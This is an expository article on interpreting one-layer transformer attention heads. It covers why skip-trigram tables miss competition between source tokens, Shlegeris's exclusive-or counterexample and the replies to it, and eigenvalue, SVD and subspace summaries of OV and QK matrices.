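The easiest problem to reduce is the by-product entries for token pairs that never occur together. We can count how often each pair occurs together in a sample of text, then either multiply the table entries by those counts or discard the pairs with a count of zero. However, multiplying by the counts makes common tokens dominate the list. A token that is 1,000 times rarer is weighted 1,000 times less, compared with only 2 times less under the rule for the 2021 listings, so patterns such as "Israel … K → nes" would probably disappear.

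To allow for correlated tokens, we can compute the pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend, which is the covariance between a source token's attention share and the head's contribution to an output token's logit. The head's contribution to the logits is $W_U W_O$ times the attention-weighted average of the value vectors, which is a vector of 64 numbers. We therefore only need to record the covariance of each token's share with those 64 numbers while running the model on text. This takes 3.2 million covariances per head, compared with 2.5 billion for the full table, and multiplying them by $W_U W_O$ gives any entry in that table.

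The covariance of "USD" with the head's contribution to "lambda" is zero, as it should be for a suppressor. "Kuala" and "Lumpur" have equal covariances with "Malaysia" under all three sets of OV entries, so the arbitrary difference between the two tokens' entries no longer matters. But "Lumpur" has the same covariance as "Kuala" even if its OV entry is 0 or −1. The pattern shows which tokens accompany a rise in the output, but not which of them cause it. It also depends on the sample, so a pattern computed on web pages may not hold for source code.

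*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses permutation feature importance, which shuffles an input and measures how much worse the predictions become. It finds that this method can still assign importance to a suppressor, though less than to the informative input. The covariance pattern assigns no importance to the suppressor.

### Adding heads up and removing them together

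If several heads share the work, we can add up their contributions. For a given source, destination and output, the sum is

$$\sum_h A^h_{ij}\, M^h_{k,w}$$

For the two heads that attend to "keep", the sum is 1.6 for all three ways of dividing the work. By-products with opposite signs in different heads also cancel. However, the sum depends on attention weights, so we need a text or an assumption about the competing sources. It also ranges over all triples of tokens, and is no longer separated into the two tables that made the weights readable. It leaves out the direct path's contribution unless we add that as well.

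A sum by source still fails on the two-head algorithm. The OV column for "keep" is empty in both heads, so its total is zero. Removing heads from the model gives more information. Suppose head A raises "mind" by 5 after "in":

| Heads left in the model | Change in "mind" after "in", with "keep" | Without "keep" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | +5 | 0 |
| A only | +5 | +5 |
| B only | 0 | −5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

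If we remove only head B and test only texts with "keep", the head seems to do nothing. In texts without "keep", removing either head alone changes the logit by 5, which suggests that both are important, but removing both changes nothing. To see the condition, we need to test all four combinations in both kinds of text.

Removing heads together also shows when one can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose the logit of the correct word is 1 below the combined score of all other words, and each of two heads raises it by 3. The model gives the correct word a probability of 0.993 with both heads, 0.881 with one, and 0.269 with neither. Removed one at a time, each head appears to contribute about 0.11, but together they contribute 0.72. In a one-layer model, the heads' contributions to the logits add up exactly, apart from the final normalisation, so this gap comes from the softmax.

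The number of combinations limits the method. Twelve heads form 66 pairs and 4,095 possible groups, and a group that matters on one text may not matter on another. Removal also acts on whole heads, so it doesn't show which entries are responsible. In the two-head algorithm, neither the removals nor the sums show that "keep" is the token that makes the difference. "Keep" affects the output only by drawing head B's attention away from the current token, and OV tables don't include effects on attention.

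## Accounting for competition among source tokens

A head's attention weights add to one, so any attention that goes to one source token comes from the others. Suppose the sources in a text raise output $k$ by $o_k$, which is the average of their OV entries weighted by attention. If we add a source $x$ that receives a weight of $A_x$, every other weight shrinks by the factor $1 - A_x$, and the output changes by

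$$(1 - A_x)\,o_k + A_x M_{k,x} - o_k = A_x\,(M_{k,x} - o_k)$$

The new token raises the output only if its OV entry is larger than the average the head was already producing. A positive entry can therefore lower a logit. To see this in the toy head, give it another source token, "bear", which "in" scores at 3, the same as "keep", and which has an OV entry of 1 for "mind":

| Sources besides the start token and "the" | Change in "mind" after "in" |
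| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| "bear" | +0.84 |
| "keep" | +1.69 |
| "keep" and "bear" | +1.37 |

If the effects of the two skip-trigrams were additive, the last row would be 2.53. But "bear" helps "mind" when "bear" is alone and hurts it when "keep" is also present. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attention depends on all the source tokens, but a list of skip-trigrams cannot represent this dependence.

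### Four strings that defeat skip-trigrams

In 2023 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, constructed a small task that a one-layer model can solve because of this competition and that no set of skip-trigrams can solve. The data consist of four equally common strings, and the model has to predict the last letter:

| String | First letter | Second letter | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
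| ACQT | A | C | T |
| ADQF | A | D | F |
| BCQF | B | C | F |
| BDQT | B | D | T |

The third letter is always Q, so the direct path can't help predict the answer. No other single letter helps either, since T and F are equally common after each of A, B, C and D. The answer depends on the first two letters together. It is T when the first letter is A or the second is D, but not both, a rule called exclusive-or.

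To prove that skip-trigrams fail, let $d$ be the logit of T minus the logit of F. In a sum of skip-trigram terms, each source letter adds a fixed amount to $d$ when the destination is Q. Call these amounts $u_A$, $u_B$, $v_C$ and $v_D$, and let $\beta$ be everything that Q contributes. Then

$$d_{AC} + d_{BD} = 2\beta + u_A + u_B + v_C + v_D = d_{AD} + d_{BC}$$

Correct predictions need both terms on the left to be positive and both terms on the right to be negative, which is impossible. Letting the amounts depend on position doesn't help, because each letter always appears in the same place. Geometrically, the four strings are the corners of a square with the Ts at opposite corners, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. A set of skip-trigrams can get three of the strings right if it gets the fourth wrong, but average loss is lowest when T and F each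 get a probability of one half for every string.

A layer with two attention heads solves the task. Their scores from the destination Q, and the output that each source raises, are as follows:

| Source | Score in head 1 | Head 1 raises | Score in head 2 | Head 2 raises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −10,000 | nothing | 10,000 | nothing |
| B | 10,000 | nothing | −10,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
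| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −10,000 | nothing | −10,000 | nothing |

If the string starts with B, head 1 puts all its attention on B and adds nothing to the logits. If the string starts with A, head 1 attends to the second letter, because A and Q have much lower scores. It then raises the logit of T if that letter is C, and of F if it is D. Head 2 swaps the roles of A and B and reverses the outputs, so it covers the strings that start with B. For "BDQ", head 1 adds nothing, and head 2 attends to D and raises the logit of T.

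The scores can be much less extreme. With 4 instead of 10,000, C gets 0.965 of head 1's attention after A and 0.018 after B, which is still enough. Kamoda and colleagues found scores of about this size in GPT-2 small after dividing them by 8. Shlegeris expected a model to learn such a solution easily, but he didn't train one on the task.

One head is not enough, even with help from the direct path. Let $w_j$ be the exponential of source $j$'s score and $m_j$ its effect on $d$ at full attention. Then $d = \beta + \sum_j w_j m_j / \sum_j w_j$, where $\beta$ is now the direct path's part alone, and multiplying by the denominator gives

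$$d \sum_j w_j = \sum_j w_j\,(m_j + \beta)$$

The denominator is positive, so the right side has the same sign as $d$. The right side is also a sum with one separate term for each letter, and the earlier proof rules out such a sum having that sign. Two heads have different denominators, and multiplying by both leaves products of terms from different letters.

The tables would show "C … Q → T" for head 1 and "C … Q → F" for head 2, with the same score and opposite effects. Adding the two OV tables hides the pattern, because C and D each raise T and F by the same amount in the sum. The selection rule behind the 2021 listings would leave out A and B because their OV columns are empty, even though they determine which head acts.

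Patterns with two sources, such as "A, C … Q → T", would solve this task but not the general problem. Suppose a source competes with $n$ others with the same score. Its attention weight is $1/(n+1)$, which is 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25 for zero to three competitors. Subtracting 0.5 from 1 for each competitor gives the right weight for one competitor but 0 for two. Adding back a third for each pair of competitors corrects the weight for two, but gives 0.5 for three, where the true weight is 0.25. Every additional competitor needs another correction. Shlegeris claims that for any fixed pattern length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something that patterns of that length cannot.

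### Olah's reply

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, welcomed the example but described it differently. He treats a skip-trigram as a pair of entries, one from each table, and the QK entry measures how strongly the head tends to use that skip-trigram. When a text contains several skip-trigrams, they compete. He compared them to proteins with different binding affinities, or tendencies to attach to other molecules. A protein with a high affinity can keep another from binding, but a table of affinities still describes both correctly. In Shlegeris's head 1, B has a far higher "affinity" than C and blocks it. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but he hadn't realised that the competition could produce this behaviour.

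He also thought Shlegeris had read a stronger claim into the paper than its authors intended. The paper claimed independence only for heads, and the entries within a head are not independent. Elhage and colleagues show that the usual way of computing an attention layer, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, equals running each head separately and adding the outputs. That remains true in the counterexample, where neither head's output depends on the other's. Olah said he meant to add a clarification to the paper with a link to the example, but the paper's comments section still had none in July 2026.

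Under Olah's definition, the two sides agree about the mathematics. The two tables, together with the softmax and the direct path, give the logits exactly (position and the final normalisation aside), but a list of skip-trigrams whose effects are summed does not.

Researchers still disagree about whether one can understand an entry on its own. Elhage and colleagues hold that multiplying out the matrices gives every parameter a meaning in terms of tokens. Shlegeris counts a parameter as understandable only if its role is clear without knowing the other parameters or the kind of text the model reads. The QK entries don't meet that standard. In head 1, the score of 0 from Q to C gives C nearly all of the attention or nearly none, depending on the scores of A and B. In a linear regression, by contrast, raising an input by one always changes the result by its coefficient. Elhage and colleagues'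 comparison with a large regression therefore fits the OV table when the attention weights are held fixed, but not the QK table.

Shlegeris seems right about single scores, though the QK table doesn't become meaningless as a result. The difference between two scores in the same row fixes the ratio of the two attention weights in every text that contains both sources. Readers can rely on such pairs, and a competitor's entry is in the same row as the entry it competes with. The practical difficulty is that a row has 50,000 entries, and one can't tell from the weights which competitors will turn up. (The two researchers also differ on how far an explanation should depend on the training data.)

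### Saturation

Neel Nanda, another author of the 2021 paper, responded to the counterexample with a quickly brainstormed list of things that one-layer heads probably do beyond plain skip-trigrams. One item concerns repetition. The notation "A … B → C" doesn't specify what happens if A occurs three times, and the effect depends on how A's score compares with the start token's.

Suppose only these two matter, because everything else scores −1,000. With $n$ copies of A, the head's total attention to A is

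$$\frac{n\,e^{s_A}}{n\,e^{s_A} + e^{s_\text{start}}}$$

Nanda's two cases are in the outer columns below, with an intermediate one between them:

| Copies of A | Start 0, A 10 | Start 0, A 0 | Start 5, A 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | over 99.99% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 75% | 2.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 91% | 6.3% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 99% | 40% |

In the first case, one copy of A takes nearly all the attention and further copies make no difference, so the head detects whether A is present. In the last case, three copies get almost exactly three times the attention of one, so the head counts them, though this breaks down for large numbers, as the bottom row shows. Nanda expected real heads to fall between these two cases. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a feature in GPT-2 small's first layer that tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

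For any head of this type, the logarithm of the ratio of A's total attention to the start token's is $s_A - s_\text{start} + \log n$, where $n$ is the number of copies of A. Ten copies of a token therefore have the same effect as one copy with a score 2.3 higher.

A counting head also looks weak in a table. At 0.7% attention, an OV entry of 2 raises a logit by only 0.013. The entry would have to be about 300 to raise the logit by 2. Even then, the selection rule for the 2021 listings could omit the token because its attention score is 0.

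### Blocking, distance and type of text

Nanda's list also includes one skip-trigram preventing another from acting, as in Shlegeris's task. The blocking token doesn't need an output of its own. In a text about castles, "keep" is often a noun for the main tower, and "mind" is then a poor guess after "in". Suppose the toy head attends from "in" to "castle" with a score of 8, and the OV column for "castle" is empty. Adding "castle" to the example text reduces the attention on "keep" from 0.844 to 0.007 and the rise in "mind" from 1.69 to 0.01. A listing would still contain "keep … in → mind" but omit "castle". For the features that Friedman and colleagues examined in GPT-2 small, 5 to 25% of the examples with a given skip-gram pattern also contained a competing token that draws attention away from it.

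Blocking also carries information in a trained toy model. Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, trained a one-layer model with two heads on sequences of integers. When the last token was 0, the sequence contained exactly two "signal" tokens from 1 to 4 (possibly the same one twice), and the rest were noise. The correct output depended on which of the ten possible pairs appeared, and the model learned to identify all of them.

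Each head learned a strict ranking of the signal tokens and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. One head's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other's was the reverse, so together they covered both signal tokens.

Suppose the pair is 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which it would not do if a 2 were present. It therefore raises the outputs for the pairs 3–3, 3–4 and 3–1, but not 3–2. By the same reasoning, the second head attends to 4 and raises the outputs for 4–4, 4–3 and 4–2. Only the output for 3 and 4 gets a contribution from both heads.

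In the first head's OV table, the row for 3 shows no support for the pair 3–2. The head doesn't need that entry, because it attends to 2 whenever the pair occurs. Someone who looked only at the row for 3 might conclude that the head had failed to learn the pair. The OV entries only make sense together with the order of preference in the QK table.

This task doesn't require blocking, however. A head that attends equally to both signal tokens can solve it if each token raises the outputs of all the pairs it belongs to. Suppose a token adds 3 to the output for its own double and 2 to the outputs for its other pairs. With tokens 3 and 4 in the sequence, the sum before dividing by the number of signal tokens is 4 for the correct pair, 3–4. It is 3 for 3–3 and 4–4, and 2 for the other pairs that contain one of the two tokens. Greenspan and Wynroe found that one head could solve the task this way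 if it had at least four dimensions. Their experiment shows that training can produce blocking even where ordinary skip-trigrams would have worked. This is perhaps more worrying for someone reading the tables than if the task had required it.

Two other items on Nanda's list also involve a competitor. A phrase such as "keep … in mind" is only likely if the words are close together, so a head should attend less to distant sources. It can do this by lowering the score with distance, but only if there is another token to attend to, because softmax would otherwise give "keep" all of the attention at any distance. Suppose "keep" scores 3 minus 0.1 for each token of distance, and the start token always scores 0. "Keep" then gets 94% of the attention at a distance of 2, 50% at 30 and 5% at 60.

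Heads may also detect the type of text. Tokens such as " return" and certain runs of whitespace are much more common in Python code than in prose. A head could attend to them from every destination and raise the logits of tokens that are common in code. Formally this is a large set of skip-trigrams, but Nanda considered it a different behaviour because, in its natural form, the effect saturates once the text contains enough of these tokens. In a list of skip-trigrams, it would probably appear as many dull entries with similar outputs, none of which alone would show what the head does.

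### A trained model for indirect objects

The clearest example in a trained model is Adhikari's one-head model, which could identify the two names in a sequence but not which one to predict. The task is an abstract version of completing a sentence like "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

With two heads, the model got every sequence right. It has no MLP layers or normalisation. The residual stream has eight dimensions and each head has four, so the two heads together are no larger than the single head that failed. There are only 60 possible sequences (six choices for the first name, five for the second and two for the repeat), and every training batch contained all of them, so the perfect score shows that the model can represent the solution, but not that it would generalise to unseen sequences.

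To find out what each head contributes, Adhikari compared its output at the final separator token with two directions, the sum of the embeddings of the correct and incorrect names and the difference between them. One head, the additive head, attends about equally to the first two names and writes mostly along the sum. The other, the contrastive head, writes mostly along the difference. In idealised form, adding the two outputs gives

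$$(\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}) + (\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}) = 2 \times \text{correct}$$

so the incorrect name cancels. The real split is less clean, as Adhikari acknowledges, because the contrastive head also writes partly along the sum. The eigenvalues of the OV matrices fit these roles. On a scale where 1 means that all the eigenvalues are positive, as one would expect from copying, the additive head scores 1 and the contrastive head 0.55.

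The contrastive head gives about half of its attention to the third name, which repeats one of the first two, and about a quarter to each of the first two. When Adhikari separated the sequences by which name was repeated, the head favoured the name that was not repeated, which is the correct answer. This can't be true of every sequence, because in a one-layer model the score from the separator to a name depends only on that name and its position. Each of the first two names therefore gets the same score in "John, Mary, John" as in "John, Mary, Mary", so the ratio of their attention weights must also be the same in both.

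Competition can still produce the preference on average. Suppose that position has no effect and that a head gives each "John" ten times as much attention as each "Mary". In "John, Mary, Mary", John gets 0.83 of the attention on names and the first Mary gets 0.08. In "Mary, John, John", Mary gets 0.05 and the first John gets 0.48, because the two Johns split the attention. Averaged over the two sequences, the correct name gets 0.44 and the earlier copy of the repeated name gets 0.28. From the averages alone, the head would seem to detect repetition, even though it only favours John over Mary. Adhikari's heads do use position, so competition explains at most part of their preference.

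Adhikari takes it as known that a skip-gram model can't do this task, and likens the result to Shlegeris's argument. Whether that is right depends on what the skip-grams may use:

- If they only register which names are present, they fail, because "John, Mary, John" and "John, Mary, Mary" contain the same names and need different answers.
- If they add a fixed amount for every copy, they also fail. Treating all names alike, let each copy add $a$ to its own name's logit and $b$ to every other name's. The correct name then gets $a + 2b$, the repeated name $2a + b$ and an absent name $3b$. The correct name beats the absent one only if $a > b$, and beats the repeated one only if $b > a$. (Treating names differently doesn't help, because averaging a solution over all ways of relabelling the names would give one that treats them alike.)
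- If they can depend on position, they succeed. A name in first or second place adds 1 to its own logit and a name in third place subtracts 1, which leaves the correct name at 1 and all the others at 0.

Adhikari's claim therefore holds for skip-grams that ignore position, while Shlegeris's proof also covers skip-grams that use it. Two heads with fixed attention weights could carry out the position rule without competition between tokens. One would copy the first two names, and the other would suppress the third.

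Better evidence for competition comes from a version of the two-head model that Adhikari trained without a position signal. This one-layer model can't use the order of the names, but it still reached about 70% accuracy. A rule based only on which names are present can't exceed 50%, so the model's predictions must also have depended on how many times each name appeared. In such a model, that count can affect predictions only through how the softmax divides attention among the tokens.

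## Summarising a matrix that is too large to read

A list of the top ten outputs for each of 50,000 source tokens has 500,000 entries, which is too many to read, yet it covers only one in 5,000 entries of an OV table. It can also miss the head's main behaviour. If every source token raises its own logit a little, the head copies, but the 50,000 entries that show this may all be too small to make the list.

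A useful summary has to detect patterns spread over many moderate entries, and it should let us compare heads. We also need to know its value for a head with random weights. Ideally, the summary wouldn't change when we add constants that don't affect the model's predictions. Few summaries in use meet this last condition without some preparation.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

An eigenvector of a square matrix $M$ is a vector that $M$ stretches or shrinks without turning it onto a different line:

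$$M v = \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The expanded OV matrix takes a weighting of source tokens and returns a list of logit changes over the same vocabulary. A positive eigenvalue therefore means that some weighted set of tokens raises the logits of those same tokens, in the same proportions. The set might be all plural words, or all the ways to capitalise one word. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, such as positive entries for male words and negative ones for female words. With a positive eigenvalue, each group then raises its own logits and lowers the other group's. A negative eigenvalue reverses these effects, and a pair of complex eigenvalues means that the matrix also rotates some combinations of tokens into others.

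Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts even when the output looks nothing like the input. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple tables,

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

where the input directions $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions $u_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are never negative. Suppose a head's only OV entry is a 2 from "keep" to "mind". It has one nonzero singular value, which is 2, but all its eigenvalues are 0, because "keep" has no effect on itself. Eigenvalues can therefore help us find copying but not patterns like "keep … in → mind".

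Computing either directly from a 50,000 by 50,000 table would be very slow. The expanded OV matrix is a product $AB$, where $A = W_U W_O$ has 64 columns and $B = W_V \hat{W}_E$ has 64 rows. Elhage and colleagues use the identity $\lambda(AB) = \lambda(BA)$ to reduce the size of the problem. If $ABv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is not zero, then

$$(BA)(Bv) = B(ABv) = \lambda\,(Bv)$$

so $Bv$ is an eigenvector of $BA$ with the same eigenvalue. $BA$ is only 64 by 64. Its nonzero eigenvalues are exactly those of the full table, and the table's other eigenvalues, at least 49,936 of them, are zero. Computing $BA$ from the two factors takes about 205 million multiplications, after which the eigenvalues take almost no time.

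The identity doesn't hold for singular values. For the head with the single entry, let $A$ be a column with a 2 for "mind" and $B$ a row with a 1 for "keep". Then $AB$ has a singular value of 2, but $BA$ is the single number 0. Elhage and colleagues mistakenly applied the identity in their software when they computed the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. They later published a correction to the one diagram this affected, which showed how strongly heads in a two-layer model use one another's output. The corrected diagram contained more connections between heads.

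The singular values of $AB$ can still be computed from a 64 by 64 matrix. Their squares are the eigenvalues of $(AB)(AB)^T$, and by the same identity the nonzero ones are also the nonzero eigenvalues of $BB^T A^T A$.

### The copying statistic

If a head copies, its OV matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues. To get one number per head, Adhikari uses

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

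which is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive real numbers and −1 if they are all negative. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. A pair such as $2.3 \pm 1.6i$ adds 4.6 to the numerator and 5.6 to the denominator, so rotation lowers the score. In Adhikari's two-head model, the contrastive head scores only 0.55 because half of its eigenvalues are complex with negative real parts.

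For a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally likely, and many are complex. This is known for Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent and normally distributed. An OV matrix is a product of several matrices and not a Ginibre matrix, but Elhage and colleagues found that its eigenvalues looked similar before training, so we can use Ginibre matrices to estimate the score's spread. For a 64 by 64 Ginibre matrix with entries of variance 1, the sum of the eigenvalues has a standard deviation of 8, and their absolute values add up to about 340. The score would therefore usually be within 0.05 of zero.

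Against this baseline, the 10 copying heads out of 12 that Elhage and colleagues found in one model are very unlikely to be due to chance. The statistic can also detect looser copying. In slightly larger models, the researchers often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb endings. This is hard to see in the entries for individual tokens, but an eigenvector can represent a whole group of words.

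Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token raises its own logit. Suppose a head affects only two tokens in the vocabulary, through this part of its OV matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so its score is a perfect 1. But the second column shows that the second token lowers its own logit by 1 (and the first token's by 3). The eigenvectors are $(1, 1)$ for eigenvalue 1 and $(3, 2)$ for eigenvalue 2, which are only about 11 degrees apart. To write the second token in terms of them, we have to subtract one from a multiple of the other:

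$$(0, 1) = 3 \times (1, 1) - (3, 2)$$

The matrix leaves the first part unchanged and doubles the part we subtract, giving $(3, 3) - (6, 4) = (-3, -1)$. This can't happen with a symmetric matrix, where eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are at right angles. Elhage and colleagues say that a matrix with positive eigenvalues is "copying on average" and treat the statistic as strong evidence rather than proof.

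The score also depends on constants that don't affect predictions. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and a head in which each token raises its own logit by 1 and leaves the other's unchanged. Both eigenvalues are 1. If we subtract 3 from every entry, the final softmax cancels the change, but the eigenvalues become −5 and 1 and the score falls from 1 to −0.67. If we subtract each column's mean before computing the eigenvalues, they are 1 and 0 in both cases, and the score is 1. The distortion should be smaller in a real head with 64 nonzero eigenvalues, but it is easy to remove.

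### The diagonal and the trace

A more direct test of copying is the diagonal of the OV matrix, where each entry is a token's effect on its own logit. Computing the whole diagonal takes only 3.2 million multiplications. Another test is how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. This requires computing a full column for each token tested, but a random sample of tokens is enough. Elhage and colleagues also suggest counting a token if it is among the $k$ tokens whose logits it raises most, since a head may raise the logit of the same word with a capital letter or a leading space slightly more.

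The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals its trace, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the counterexample, $1 + 2 = 4 + (-1)$. The average effect of a token on itself is therefore the sum of the eigenvalues divided by 50,000. The measures usually agree because of this link, but they can come apart. In the table below, each head affects only two tokens in a large vocabulary:

| OV entries (rows) | Eigenvalues | Score | Trace | Tokens that raise themselves | Tokens that raise themselves most |
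| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| (4, −3) and (2, −1) | 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| (2, 3) and (3, 2) | 5, −1 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| (10, 0) and (0, −1) | 10, −1 | 0.82 | 9 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The third head could be copying a word that has two spellings, each of which raises the other slightly more than itself. It scores zero on the strictest test, although most people would call what it does copying. In the last row, one strong token makes it hard to see that the other suppresses itself. Elhage and colleagues found that all these measures indicated copying in their models, with the large majority of diagonal entries positive, but they didn't consider any of them a fully robust definition.

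The eigenvalue score also applies to the QK matrix, where positive eigenvalues suggest that tokens attend to themselves or to similar tokens. One of Adhikari's heads scores −0.65 for its QK matrix. QK scores need more care because adding a constant to a row of the matrix changes that row's diagonal entry, and therefore the trace, without changing any attention weight.

A score near zero is also ambiguous, because strong positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) provides evidence that this is common. It splits each head's matrix into a symmetric part and a remainder. Depending on the model, 76 to 99% of heads were more symmetric than a random baseline. But the positive eigenvalues of the symmetric part largely mirrored the negative ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect mirroring, the typical head in each model scored between 0.77 and 0.87.

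### What the leading directions show

SVD can summarise heads that don't copy. In an OV matrix, each term $\sigma_i u_i v_i^T$ pairs a direction the head reads with a direction it writes, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies this to CLIP, a model that relates images to text. In a QK matrix, one direction weights destination tokens and the other weights source tokens. If the first few singular values are much larger than the rest, a few pairs describe most of the matrix.

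Researchers can read a direction in the residual stream by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a ranked list of tokens. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) does this for selected heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. Both ends of the list matter, because reversing the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves their product unchanged. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) therefore treats the two ends as separate features. For a model with 512 heads, taking both ends of the top three singular vectors for queries, keys, values and outputs gives 12,288 features to explain. The paper explains each feature using the passages that activate it most strongly in 5 million tokens of text, so this summary depends on text as well as weights.

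Intervening on a direction is a stronger test than reading its tokens. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, identified single directions in OV matrices that relate to gender. Scaling or swapping these directions controlled which gendered pronoun the model predicted. This shows that one direction within a head can have a distinct function, but not that most leading directions do.

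Constants added to rows can dominate the decomposition of a QK matrix. The toy head's scores for the start token, "the" and "keep" are 0, 1 and 3 from "in", and 2, −5 and 4 from "at". Its singular values are 6.8 and 2.9. The leading direction has most of its destination weight on "at" and separates "keep" from "the", with source weights of 0.66 and −0.69. If we add 10 to every score from "in", the head behaves as before, but its singular values become 19.8 and 6.6. The leading direction now has almost all of its destination weight on "in", with weights of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.67 on the three sources. The head therefore appears mainly to attend from "in" to everything. Subtracting the average key vector before the decomposition prevents this. On the OV side, subtracting each column's mean prevents the same problem.

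An SVD also ignores token frequency. Its first few terms give the closest approximation to a table when every entry counts equally. Suppose 300 rare tokens each raise the same output by 1, and a common token raises a different output by 10. The singular values are $\sqrt{300} \approx 17.3$ for the rare tokens and 10 for the common one, so the rare tokens come first even if they hardly ever appear. If we multiply each source token's column by the square root of the token's frequency, the decomposition instead minimises the average error over source tokens as they occur in text. This is more useful for studying running text, but it pushes rare, specific patterns down the list.

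Large singular values also don't determine what attention does. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) shows this with two score matrices for a pair of tokens. In the first matrix, the first token's score for itself is $t$ and all other scores are 0. In the second matrix, the second token's score for itself is $t$ instead. Both matrices have singular values of $t$ and 0. The first token can only attend to itself, so its high score in the first matrix has no effect, and the second token divides its attention equally between the two tokens. With the second matrix, the second token gives itself $e^t/(e^t+1)$ of its attention, or 99.3% when $t$ is 5.

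### Comparing heads without their magnitudes

Dominant directions can also distort comparisons between heads. Elhage and colleagues used the Composition Score to measure how much a later head reads of what an earlier one writes. They multiplied the relevant matrices and divided the Frobenius norm of the result by the product of the two matrices' norms. Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that this score depends too heavily on a few directions with large singular values. They compare only the subspaces (sets of directions) that each head can read or write, and ignore how strongly the head uses them.

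Their measure, the projection kernel, is based on principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. With $m$ dimensions on each side, the kernel is

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and $m$ if they are identical. If they share exactly three directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 3.

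The two measures can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose an earlier head writes to direction $a$ with strength 10 and to direction $b$ with strength 1. Two later heads each read two directions:

| Later head reads | Composition Score | Projection kernel (maximum 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ at strength 10, $c$ at strength 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| $a$ at strength 1, $b$ at strength 10 | 0.14 | 2 |

The first head shares only one direction with the earlier head, but it is the strongest direction for both. The second head shares both directions, but weights them in proportions that don't match the earlier head's. Which measure is better depends on the question. How strongly a head uses a direction affects what it computes, yet the projection kernel counts a barely used direction as much as the main one. However, the projection kernel is less likely to give a high score to two heads that share only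 one strong direction.

In GPT-2 small, two random 64-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional residual stream would have a projection kernel of about 5.33, with a standard deviation of 0.11. This small spread makes moderate overlaps easy to detect, although even the least structured comparisons between real heads varied more than random subspaces would.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the two measures by checking how well highly ranked pairs of heads picked out 36 heads with known roles in the indirect-object task. On a precision–recall measure where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the Composition Score 0.265. The projection kernel also had the highest average in two other small models. For connections from one head's output to another's values, however, two older similarity measures did clearly better in GPT-2 small. Because the labels come from one task, the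 test could count real connections as mistakes. The projection kernel and the Composition Score were strongly correlated over all pairs, but hardly at all among pairs in the top 3% of either.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also used the subspaces to describe individual heads. They subtracted the average unembedding vector from each token's, normalised the result, and looked for the tokens with the longest projections onto the head's output subspace. For one head these were personal pronouns, for another punctuation marks, and for a third many were words about politics. A long projection means that the head can write strongly in a token's direction, but it doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers that token's logit. When they ran the model on web text to see which words the heads favoured, they found no meaningful pattern.

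### A head that one direction almost describes

A good summary of a head should let us predict what the model does on inputs we haven't tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by using an interpretation of the weights to prove guarantees about model performance. They trained 151 one-layer models, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

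The largest singular value of the QK matrix is about 7,800, and the next is about 13. On the destination side, the leading direction is nearly constant, so the score hardly depends on which token is attending. On the source side, it rises steadily with the integer. After division by $\sqrt{32}$ for a 32-dimensional head, each step of 1 raises the score by about 1.24, which gives the larger integer about 3.4 times as much attention. One slope therefore summarises almost all of the 4,096 scores. Row constants can't explain this direction, because it varies between sources, but subtracting the average query vector would remove almost all of it.

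The head attends to the largest integer, and its OV matrix copies that integer. Every integer above about 6 raises its own logit more than any other logit, and the other entries in the matrix are about 22 lower on average. The exceptions among smaller integers hardly matter, because only about one sequence in 10,000 consists entirely of integers that small.

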